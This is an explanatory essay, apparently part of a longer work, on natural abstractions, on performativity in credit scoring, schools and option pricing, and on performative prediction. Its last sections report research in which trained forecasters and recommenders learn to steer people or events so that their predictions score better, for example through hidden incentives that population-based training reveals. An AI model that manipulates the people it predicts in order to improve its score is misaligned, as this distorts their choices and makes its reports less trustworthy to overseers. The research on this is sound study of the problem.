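John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that abstraction is "mostly about the structure of the world". On this view, different minds converge on the same abstractions because they face the same world. But a deployed model can change that world, so a concept that was natural when the model learned it may not be natural a few years later.

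### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea an exact form. Observables are the things an observer can measure, and a latent is a hidden variable in the observer's model that explains them. Divide the observables into two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
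- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>.

Their standard example is a gas at steady state in a closed container, with two small chunks of it some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. The temperature satisfies redundancy because an observer can estimate it very precisely from either chunk. It satisfies mediation because an observer who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in the other, since chaotic motion has scrambled everything else.

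A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk mediates, since it leaves nothing about that chunk to learn, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Either chunk shows that the container holds a gas, but that fact explains none of the match between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is both the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant.

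Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. People's heights and weights are correlated, for instance, but no single hidden number both explains the correlation and follows exactly from either measurement. Most interesting cases are approximate. Redundancy then means that

H(Λ | X<sub>i</sub>) ≤ δ for each part,

where H is the entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing that part. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

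### Why two observers can translate

Suppose that two observers, Alice and Bob, perhaps a person and an AI system, make identical predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> but explain them with different latents. Both latents mediate between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, as a full explanation should. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural.

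In the exact case, one direction takes four steps:

1. Fix the value of Bob's latent. Because it mediates, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are now independent.
2. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from X<sub>1</sub> or from X<sub>2</sub> and always get the same answer. Bob makes the same predictions, so the two answers always agree in his model too.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Otherwise they would sometimes differ.
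4. Fixing Bob's latent has therefore fixed Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

The other direction follows from Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could choose X<sub>1</sub> itself, which trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X<sub>1</sub>. He could equally choose X<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of X<sub>2</sub>, which is what redundancy means. If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's latent into their own.

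Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in translation. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Any bias is equally likely beforehand. The second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty about the majority of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

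### The theorem covers one world at a time

Both conditions describe a single distribution over observables. A latent can be natural in the data that one deployed model produces, D(θ), but not in the data that another produces, D(θ′). The theorem guarantees that observers of the same world can translate between their latents, but not that a latent will persist when the world changes.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also does not guarantee translation between an observer of the old world and an observer of the new one. It allows for error in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the observers agree exactly about the observables. A credit model trained on last year's applicants and a loan officer who deals with this year's may differ about them. If deploying the model changed the applicants, the deployment itself made the theorem inapplicable.

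The theory can describe one kind of persistence. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system that changes from step to step under fixed random rules. One component of its state almost certainly stays the same over a long period, while the rest gets scrambled. An observer could determine the stable component from either the early state or the late one, and it accounts for whatever the two have in common, so it is approximately natural between them. But deploying a model can change the rules, and the new rules may not preserve that component.

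The same idea suggests a test that Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss. A lender could treat people's records from before and after a deployment as the two parts and look for natural latents between them. Any latent that passed would have survived that deployment. However, the lender would need matched records for the same people, and could run the test only after the deployment had done its damage.

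If a category has a fixed list of possible values, entropy varies continuously with the distribution, so a deployment that alters few records can weaken redundancy only a little. A low sensitivity, ε, therefore protects an abstraction against one small update to a model, but not against years of updates that all shift the data in the same direction.

### How a deployed model can break the conditions

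The definitions imply at least two ways for a deployed model to undo a natural latent, although Wentworth and Lorell consider neither.

Faking weakens redundancy. In the earlier example, the sign of creditworthiness was wrong for 5 per cent of each group, until 40 per cent of the uncreditworthy applicants without it learned to fake it. The table shows a lender's uncertainty, in bits, about whether an applicant is creditworthy, before and after the lender checks for the sign.

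| | Before checking | After checking | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Some fake the sign | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Some become creditworthy | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Faking removes almost two-thirds of the information in the sign. Real improvement also reduces the information, but only because the lender has less to find out once 70 per cent of applicants are creditworthy. The lender's uncertainty after seeing the sign falls. Redundancy can therefore survive a change in who belongs to the category, but not a change in the evidence for membership.

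Other records may still identify creditworthy people after the sign has failed. But redundancy requires every part to reveal the latent on its own, so one corrupted record breaks it. The lender can drop that record and look for a natural latent over the others, but each record dropped leaves fewer to check against one another.

Decisions that affect several records at once break mediation. If 10 per cent of 1,000 creditworthy borrowers are late with the rent and 10 per cent are late with the phone bill, and the two are independent, then 10 people are late with both. A bank's model now wrongly rates 100 of the 1,000 as bad risks, and the bank charges them a high interest rate. The extra cost raises their chance of being late to 50 per cent for each bill.

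Of the 1,000 creditworthy borrowers, 140 are now late with the rent, 140 with the phone bill and 34 with both. Those who are late with the rent have a 24 per cent chance of being late with the phone bill, compared with 12 per cent for those who pay the rent on time. Creditworthiness no longer accounts for all of the correlation between the two records, because the bank's decision has affected both. A lender who still treats them as independent evidence will be too confident when they agree.

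The bank could restore mediation by adding the interest rate to the latent, since the two records are independent given both creditworthiness and the rate. But this weakens redundancy, because nobody can reliably infer the rate from either record. For example, only 50 of the 140 people who are late with the rent are paying the high rate. If the rate affected every record strongly enough, the bank's own label would become easy to infer from any of them, so a category can also become more natural.

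### True Names

Wentworth's answer to Goodhart's law is to look for better definitions. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation robust enough to survive heavy optimisation. His example is an electronic device that must not leak secrets through stray radio signals. If an engineer only ensures that the stray signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary could still recover information from subtler statistical patterns. Zero mutual information prevents this, because the stray signal then reveals nothing about the inner ones.

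A leak can carry information about a signal even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the inner signal is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the device leaks the signal's square. The correlation is zero, but anyone who observes the leak can tell whether the signal was 0. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, out of the signal's total of 1.58.

Bad definitions, on the other hand, fail when something optimises for them. Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it by number, and great lumps of steel when they rewarded it by weight. Competition and reputation eventually produced good nails without a formal definition of one. He doubts that this will work for AI developers, because a system that optimises a poor proxy may look fine at first.

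Developers would also need a way to recognise a True Name. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth compares the search to Newton's work on force, mass and acceleration. Newton had to get several concepts right together, and the simple equation connecting them was the evidence that he had.

One objection is that nobody can verify zero mutual information from a finite set of measurements, so every real definition is still a proxy. The usual reply is that errors don't matter if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is always within δ of the true value, maximising it gives a true value within 2δ of the best possible, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. Goodhart's law therefore does serious damage only if optimisation leads to a place where the proxy is badly wrong.

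The reply is sound, but the condition can be hard to meet when people respond to a proxy. The credit sign was rarely wrong until people began to fake it, and the lender had no earlier data on people trying to deceive it.

A True Name also protects only part of what a decision-maker needs. Suppose a lender defines a creditworthy applicant as one who would repay a standard loan at the ordinary rate. Faking a sign of creditworthiness changes what the lender can observe, but not who meets that definition. The engineer can build zero mutual information into the device because the engineer controls it, but the lender doesn't control the applicants. A concept can therefore keep its True Name and lose its naturalness, because a robust definition fixes what a word refers to, but people rely on redundancy to find it.

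Wentworth suggests looking for True Names by examining many instances of a concept and extracting the same formulation from each. This method also relies on redundancy. If one widely used system has shaped most of the instances, the shared formulation may reflect only what that system rewards.

### Natural for whom?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mainly because the minds are alike. Its main example is a game played on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and flips colours. System A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. System B scores points for a white outer rim and a black inner block. If both must use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle". If A has unlimited memory, it needs no concepts, because it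 can store a separate instruction for every square.

The essay concludes that two systems will converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. It argues that so many conditions bring the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Defenders who replied to the essay agreed that the environments must be similar, but they expect senses to matter less as systems become more capable, since people learned to use the concept of infrared light without being able to see it. They also expect highly capable systems with different goals to share abstractions, because doing without them would take enormous amounts of computation or data. One defender said that a lack of convergence among such systems would count heavily against the hypothesis. That makes the hypothesis testable, though "highly capable" would need a definition that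 doesn't already include having the right concepts.

Another reply is that the answer depends on whether the players count as part of nature. If they do, "top half" is a natural abstraction while A plays and "rim" is one while B plays. If A and B share a board, both concepts are natural, because each player has to predict what the other will do. This saves the hypothesis but makes natural abstractions depend on who is playing. If B replaces A, "top half" stops being useful to anyone watching the game, even though the board and its rules are the same. A deployed model is also a player, so it can change which abstractions are natural in its environment.

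The case for natural abstractions is stronger in physics than in lending. Even someone who cares only about one molecule in a gas has reason to use temperature, pressure and volume. Chaos soon makes the molecule's motion unpredictable without extraordinarily precise measurements, and those three quantities are then about the best information available. Lenders face no comparable limit that would make them all sort borrowers the same way. A bank that earns its money from interest wants people who pay on time, while one that earns it from late fees may prefer people who pay late but always pay in the end.

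The choice of parts raises a similar problem. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. If a physicist instead records the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other, only the midpoint reveals the side, and the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physics is local, so neighbouring regions of space are the obvious parts to use. Financial records have no spatial layout that would settle the choice in the same way. When two lenders start sharing a file, two parts become one, which leaves one fewer independent source for checking an abstraction that was redundant across them.

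Other critics found the theory oversold. Some of the earlier theorems held only for infinitely many variables, and one critic complained that they didn't apply to finite collections of real objects, such as windows. Natural Latents answers this objection with a theorem that needs only two observables and has explicit error bounds. It doesn't answer the objection that a function can exist without anyone being able to compute it. For example, an encrypted message and its key determine the original text, but if the key is a function of public numbers that nobody can factorise, knowing that a translation exists doesn't help anyone read the message.

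It is also uncertain how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs of convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the likely meanings. Neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks, which suggests that their internal representations are similar. But those networks learned from photographs and text that people made, often the same ones. As more of that material comes from earlier models, later models may share concepts because they trained on the same models' output, which would make their agreement weaker evidence about the world.

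### Which abstractions are cheap to break?

Temperature is the strongest example of a natural abstraction, and it is also hard to disrupt. Holding a match under a thermostat's sensor corrupts one reading, but thermometers elsewhere in the room would still give the right temperature. Removing this redundancy would require keeping different parts of the room at different temperatures, as a refrigerator does. That takes insulation and a steady supply of power, and when the power fails, the temperatures even out again.

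Adding a refrigerator to a kitchen doesn't ruin the concept of temperature. The kitchen now has two temperatures instead of one, each natural over its own region, so the single latent "the temperature of the kitchen" no longer exists.

A credit class has much less protection because borrowers, unlike molecules, can gain from giving a false reading. If a scoring rule relies on an easily changed habit, such as sending texts in the Kenyan phone experiment, people have an incentive to change that habit to get a loan. Nothing makes the habit a more accurate sign of creditworthiness again while the reward lasts, since a trick that works for one borrower will spread to others.

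Biological species come somewhere between the two. A botanist can identify a tree from its leaves, bark or DNA, and nobody can easily disguise all three. Breeders can change them together over many generations, as cannabis growers did, but this produces a real new variety rather than disguising the old one.

Lenders can make a credit class harder to break by combining records. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping rolls when estimating a die's bias from 1,000 of them. Their guarantee is poor if each roll counts as a separate observable, because the errors add up, and much better if the rolls form two batches of 500. Either batch gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, although a single roll gives very little information about it.

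Suppose a lender accepts applicants who show at least two of three signs of creditworthiness. Each sign is wrong for 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants and 5 per cent of uncreditworthy ones, and the errors are independent. Knowing whether an applicant was accepted leaves 0.06 bits of uncertainty about their creditworthiness. If 40 per cent of the uncreditworthy applicants who lack the first sign learn to fake it, the uncertainty rises to 0.16 bits. If the lender used only the first sign, the same faking would raise the uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.74 bits.

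The protection depends on the three signs staying separate. It would disappear if an app altered all three, or if a lender's own decisions affected all three. Adding signs therefore helps less than it seems to if every sign passes through the same phone or every institution consults the same score.

Concepts inside an AI system also differ in how easily people can fake the features they depend on. Suppose researchers find a variable in a search assistant that closely matches the human concept of a reliable source. Before the assistant's release, pages with many citations may have been more reliable. If the assistant then sends readers to such pages, publishers have a reason to add citations without checking their facts. The variable may keep responding to the same features while matching the human concept less and less. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison after release, on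 pages written by people who know how the assistant chooses pages. A variable that matched temperature would not need this check, since no one could profit by making the air seem warmer or colder than it is.

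## Can a deployed system make an arbitrary category real?

Deploying a model can create a natural abstraction as well as undo one. A label that initially describes nothing about people can come to describe them well if an institution treats them according to it.

Suppose a school flips a coin for each of 1,000 new pupils and writes A or B on the register. The teachers think the letters measure mathematical talent and give the pupils marked A extra maths lessons. Records from before the flip carry no information about a pupil's letter, so the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Suppose each later record, such as a test result or a choice of course, matches the pupil's letter 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. One record then leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and three together leave about 0.04.

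The letter now comes close to being a natural latent, since it can be inferred from each record and explains why the records agree. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists when two parts of the data obey a deterministic constraint and are otherwise independent. The extra lessons impose an approximate constraint of this kind. If two yes-or-no records were unrelated before the lessons, they would have agreed for about 500 of the 1,000 pupils, but they now agree for about 905. With several such records per pupil, a researcher who had never seen the register could use a standard clustering method to find two groups that closely match the coin flips.

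The fit doesn't show where the groups came from. The letter would fit the records equally well if it stood for a talent the pupils had before they arrived, because the conditions for a natural latent describe how variables vary together without specifying the cause.

### Option prices before and after 1987

In one well-documented case from financial markets, a theory may have helped to make itself true. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a set price, called the strike price. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options are worth, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago.

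One input to the Black-Scholes formula is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price fluctuates. Nobody can observe volatility directly, but economists can work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility at which the formula would give that price. If the model is right, options on the same share that differ only in strike price should all imply the same volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

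Traders looked for options that departed from the same line. Suppose one option implies a volatility of 20 per cent and another implies 25. A trader who trusts the model buys the first, which looks cheap, and sells the second. If enough traders do this, the two prices move until both options imply about 22 or 23 per cent, and an economist who then tests the model finds a flatter line.

*Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded because traders used it this way and markets changed to fit its assumptions, not because it described an existing pattern of prices. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) distinguishes several ways an economic theory can be performative. The table applies them to the school's belief that A's are better at maths.

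| Kind | What it requires | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the theory in practice | Teachers consult the letters |
| Effective performativity | Using it makes a difference | Teachers change their lessons because of the letters |
| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the world more like the theory | A's get extra maths and become better at it |
| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the world less like the theory | B's get extra maths to catch up and overtake the A's |

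MacKenzie named the third kind after the sociologist Barry Barnes. He prefers this term to Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" partly because a theory can act through procedures and devices as well as beliefs. Black sold printed sheets of option values for use on the trading floor, and a trader could follow them without understanding the model or even believing it.

The fit did not last beyond 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. Since then, the line has not been flat, because options that protect against a crash have tended to imply higher volatility than others, a pattern called the volatility skew. Investors using portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory, sold as prices fell, which may have deepened the crash. If so, using the theory helped to end the conditions in which it worked. But MacKenzie and Bamford observe in *Counterperformativity*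 that markets seldom if ever behave exactly as a model assumes, so a poor fit alone does not show counterperformativity.

The theory may have created only part of the earlier fit. Healy (2006) argues in *MacKenzie's Engine* that traders adopted the formula partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options. MacKenzie accepts that a formula giving double the correct values could not have lasted. In the theory, a trader can copy an option's payoff by holding simpler assets and continually adjusting the amounts. If the option costs more than the copy, the trader can sell the option, buy the copy and keep the difference. There is no such check on the school's letters, because nobody loses money if a pupil with no special talent gets extra maths lessons.

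Healy also points out that people could have used a wrong formula for both trading and testing, so the similarity between the two can't explain why this formula succeeded. Easier credit, faster communications and the end of fixed commissions for brokers also brought markets closer to the theory's assumptions.

Older markets provide a comparison because their traders did not have the Black–Scholes formula. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, studied warrants, a type of option, on the Johannesburg exchange between 1909 and 1922 and concluded that investors already understood pricing intuitively. *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton*, which David Chambers co-wrote, found that commodity options between the world wars were no more mispriced than modern ones. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2019), the economist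 John Maynard Keynes traded tin and copper options in the 1920s at prices fairly close to those the formula gives.

These findings count against the idea that the theory created the general pattern of option prices. But Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets and Implied Volatility*, found that modern prices are much closer to the model's than nineteenth-century prices were, and that there was also a skew in the nineteenth century. The flatter line before 1987 may therefore have been a temporary exception, as we would expect if traders had used the model to flatten it. The other changes in the market could also have contributed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

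### Forests, surnames and land

Governments can remake things to fit their records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott calls their aim "legibility", meaning that officials can understand and manage a place from standardised information about it.

In the late eighteenth century, German foresters developed tables to estimate how much timber a forest would yield. The tables worked best for trees of the same species and age, and foresters increasingly replaced mixed woodland with rows of such trees, often Norway spruce. A few numbers could then describe a forest accurately. The first plantings did well, but later ones grew less well as the soil deteriorated. The simplified category had come to describe the trees well, but it left out what they needed to keep growing.

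Land records could have a similar effect. Villagers might share a field or hold rights to it only in certain seasons, but many official maps could show only one owner per plot. When courts enforced the maps, shared rights could disappear, and landholding came to resemble the maps.

It is hard to tell how much the records mattered in these cases. Foresters might have planted spruce for its timber even without the tables, and landowners might have fenced off common land without the maps. The effect of records is clearer in Scott's example of surnames in the Philippines. In 1849, the Spanish governor ordered officials to assign surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Officials often gave each town a few pages, so in some places most families got surnames starting with the same letter.

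A surname's first letter could then show where a family came from, much as later records in the school show how the coin flips landed. Nothing about the towns explains why one should have names in R and another names in S, so the catalogue is a far more convincing cause than any earlier difference between the families. The pattern outlasted the policy because parents passed the names on to their children.

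### A model inside the world it describes

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a person playing a video game with an agent acting in the real world. The player is outside the game and affects it only through a controller. An embedded agent is part of the environment it tries to understand, so its own model and decisions are among the facts it has to explain.

The school's register is part of the school in this sense. The letters cause the lessons, the lessons change the pupils, and the pupils produce the next set of records. A model trained on those records might treat the letters as a fact about the pupils, even though they are also an effect of an earlier decision. An embedded agent is also smaller than its environment, so it has to use a simplified description of it. If the agent acts on that description, the simplifications can affect what it observes.

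Demski and Garrabrant also describe how an agent's false belief about its options can prevent its own correction. Their example is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn and takes $10 if it finds none.

1. Consider the statement "taking $5 earns $5, and taking $10 earns $0".
2. If the agent proves this statement, it takes the $5.
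3. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half also counts as true in formal logic, because the agent does not take the $10 and an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a statement is provable whenever the system can prove that a proof of it would make it true.

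An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, so thinking for longer doesn't help. This agent is a mathematical construction, and the example doesn't show that deployed AI systems reason this way. But an ordinary institution can get stuck for a simpler reason. If the school keeps B's out of advanced maths, it never sees how they would have done there, just as a bank never sees whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

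One remedy is to try every action occasionally, but the trials have to resemble normal use. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that takes the path on the right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. The agent would learn what happens when it goes right while damaged, which is weak evidence about what would happen if it chose to go right. A B who enters advanced maths through a clerical error, a month late and without the textbook, is similarly weak evidence about how other B's would do.

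### Can a category that people made explain anything?

Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category that reflects a real division in the world. On the traditional view, such a division is independent of human minds, and good explanations depend on finding it. In *Theorizing with a Purpose*, Haslanger questions whether a category must be independent of human minds to be useful in explanations. Her example is the cockapoo, a dog that people bred partly because it sheds little hair. Cockapoos would not exist without human preferences, but the category still helps to explain why a particular dog sheds little and why people with allergies buy it.

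Haslanger argues that a good theory selects the truths that matter for a legitimate question, and that questions differ. A complete physical description of a cockapoo might leave out what a buyer or an economist needs to know. This is her reply to traditional philosophers, who might object that such explanations are only everyday ones and that real kinds are those of physics or some other fundamental science. She is still a realist about kinds, because once people have chosen a question, it is not up to them which differences in the world answer it.

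Haslanger illustrates this with a dog park that reserves one area for dogs under 20 pounds. The local animal commission chose the limit, but whether a dog qualifies depends on its weight. Following the philosopher Brian Epstein, she says the decision "anchors" the category and the weight "grounds" membership in it. A social decision can therefore establish a category whose members share a purely physical property.

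At first, only the school's register determines who is an A. If an employer later uses "A-type" to mean anyone with strong maths skills, membership depends on those skills instead. The two definitions cover mostly the same people, but a B who taught herself maths now counts as A-type. This change of definition resembles those in Hacking's looping effect, and it gives the category a basis it did not have when the school flipped the coins.

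Haslanger warns that people can build institutions around a category that doesn't yet track a real kind. She suggests that race began this way and came to track a kind only "after much damage". A racial category may then help to explain differences in wealth or health because people have treated its members differently. That doesn't support the original belief that the differences were natural.

The letters are similar. "She is an A" explains why a pupil is likely to do well in maths. That explanation is good enough for an employer who wants to predict her test score, but it is a bad one for a head teacher who wants to know whether B's would benefit from the same lessons.

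### Telling a discovered category from a made one

The head teacher is asking what would happen under a different policy, so answering requires an intervention. Suppose the school doesn't know whether its letters came from a coin or from a good test of talent. For the next intake, it keeps the original letters secret and gives teachers a randomly shuffled set. The table shows how often a pupil's later record would match the original letter and how often it would match the shuffled one.

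| What produces the differences | Match with the letter, no shuffling | Match with the original letter, after shuffling | Match with the shuffled letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing talent | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Treatment based on the letter | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Talent for half the pupils, treatment for the other half | 95% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Shuffling the letters makes it possible to tell the cases apart because it breaks the link between a pupil's original letter and the pupil's treatment. Without shuffling, the letters fit equally well in every case, and more records of the same kind would not help.

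Most real categories probably belong in the last row. If the bank in the earlier coin example shuffled its forecasts among all applicants before setting interest rates, the gap between the two groups' repayment rates would shrink from 50 percentage points to 40. The bank's use of its forecasts therefore caused ten points of the gap, and the other 40 were a difference that already existed.

Stopping the treatment tests what keeps the category going, rather than what created it. A category can outlast the policy that created it. The A's may remain better at maths for years after the extra lessons end, and Filipino families kept their surnames after officials stopped assigning them. To find out whether the policy created the category, the school has to look at new pupils whom the lessons have not yet changed.

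Nobody can shuffle the history of a financial market in this way, so the dispute over Black-Scholes relies on comparisons with older markets. MacKenzie acknowledges that even if the market clearly moved towards the model after traders adopted it, this would not prove that their adopting it caused the move. An institution that assigns the labels itself can run the experiment. If later records follow the shuffled letters, the A's really are better at maths than the B's, but their letters were never a reason to give them the extra lessons.

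## Would a system trained only to predict learn to make the world more predictable?

A system trained to predict accurately scores better when people become easier to predict, so it might learn to make them more predictable. The school that flipped coins had no such incentive, because it gained nothing when its letters came true. A system could learn this only if people respond to its predictions, influencing events improves its score, and its training favours models that exert such influence. Each condition can hold without the others, so experiments showing that people follow predictions don't show that any training procedure teaches a model to exploit this.

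### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happens. Let S(p, q) be the average score for announcing the probability p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

which means that no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. Squared error is strictly proper once its sign is reversed, so that higher is better. So is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the score that language models learn to raise when they predict the next word.

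As in the coin example, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². If the true probability q is 30 per cent, an honest forecast p of 30 per cent has an expected error of 0.21, while forecasts of 10 and 50 per cent both have 0.25. The honest forecast has the lowest expected error because the forecaster can change only the second term. This assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out.

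A forecast that changes q can lower the first term too. Suppose an event would have a 10 per cent chance of happening if the system announced 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance if it announced 50 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected error is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so a system that minimises error announces 10 per cent whatever people want. People may welcome the lower probability if the event is a bank failure, but not if it is a ceasefire.

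In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for how readers react, publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The table uses that formula to calculate the squared error of these three forecasts and of the best forecast near each end of the scale.

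| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI would score best by announcing that a bank run is certain. This would slightly overstate the chance of a run, but it would make one as likely as any forecast could and leave the least uncertainty about what readers will do.

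Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a population in which the only honest forecast doesn't score best, even though any change in the forecast shifts the true probabilities by a smaller amount. If people's reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

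With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly people react can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But every rule with a tight guarantee makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. Such a rule also still favours some honest forecasts over others. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every population within the limit.

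Other proposals change the set-up. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes predictors compete for a fixed total score. A predictor then gains no advantage by making the world more predictable, because the change helps its competitors just as much.

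A developer can also keep the ordinary score and rely on retraining. This works because a performatively stable forecast is honest in this setting, and retraining never compares one honest forecast with another.

### What the training procedure selects for

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video service that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. Suppose the video's actual average watch time is 10 minutes due to its quality, plus half the predicted time. A service that starts by predicting zero and repeatedly retrains will settle at 20 minutes, half of it due to its own predictions. Each update only fitted the latest records, so none favoured 20 minutes over 10.

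Ordinary retraining can therefore have a large influence that training did not select for, and sometimes this makes people more predictable. In Jin and colleagues' example, users left a service that predicted them badly, and the service's prediction loss fell to zero. But in Miller and colleagues' example, every round of retraining raised the performative risk.

Selection among deployed models can favour forecasts that make outcomes more predictable, even when retraining changes nothing. Suppose a company runs 20 forecasters, each in its own city, in the earlier example where a forecast of either 10 or 50 per cent comes true. Ten announce 10 per cent and ten announce 50. Retraining changes none of them, because every forecast already fits its own city's records. But if the company replaces the ten with the largest errors, which are those announcing 50 per cent, with copies of the other ten,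 all 20 will announce 10 per cent after one round.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would act on it with enough capacity and training. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers each round, both with an average of zero. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

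If both numbers have a variance of 1, the intended answer has a total expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 every time adds 0.25 to the error on one number but removes all the error on the other, for a total of 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent did not find this strategy because the benefit comes a round later, and the gradient of the current loss does not include it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models in large populations now often learned the strategy. More frequent replacement made this more likely, as did larger populations, which are more likely to contain a model that finds the strategy by chance.

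Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. They set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate. The basic algorithm again behaved as intended, but population-based training often did not.

Cooperation can also arise without selection among models over long periods. In three of five runs without such selection, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just when it is being rewarded for having cooperated before, and the algorithm credits that reward to the present action. A developer therefore can't remove the incentive just by setting a system to ignore future rewards.

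As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each model to a different copy of the environment every round. Any benefit from a model's influence then goes to another model, so influence no longer helps a model survive. This brought the behaviour close to its original level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

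It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests further and faster. Among models with more than 60 per cent accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation made interests drift by design, so the result shows only that selection can speed up a change that people are already prone to.

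### Rewards that a system can influence

Many deployed systems also learn from clicks or approval, and people's standards for approval can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on a person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

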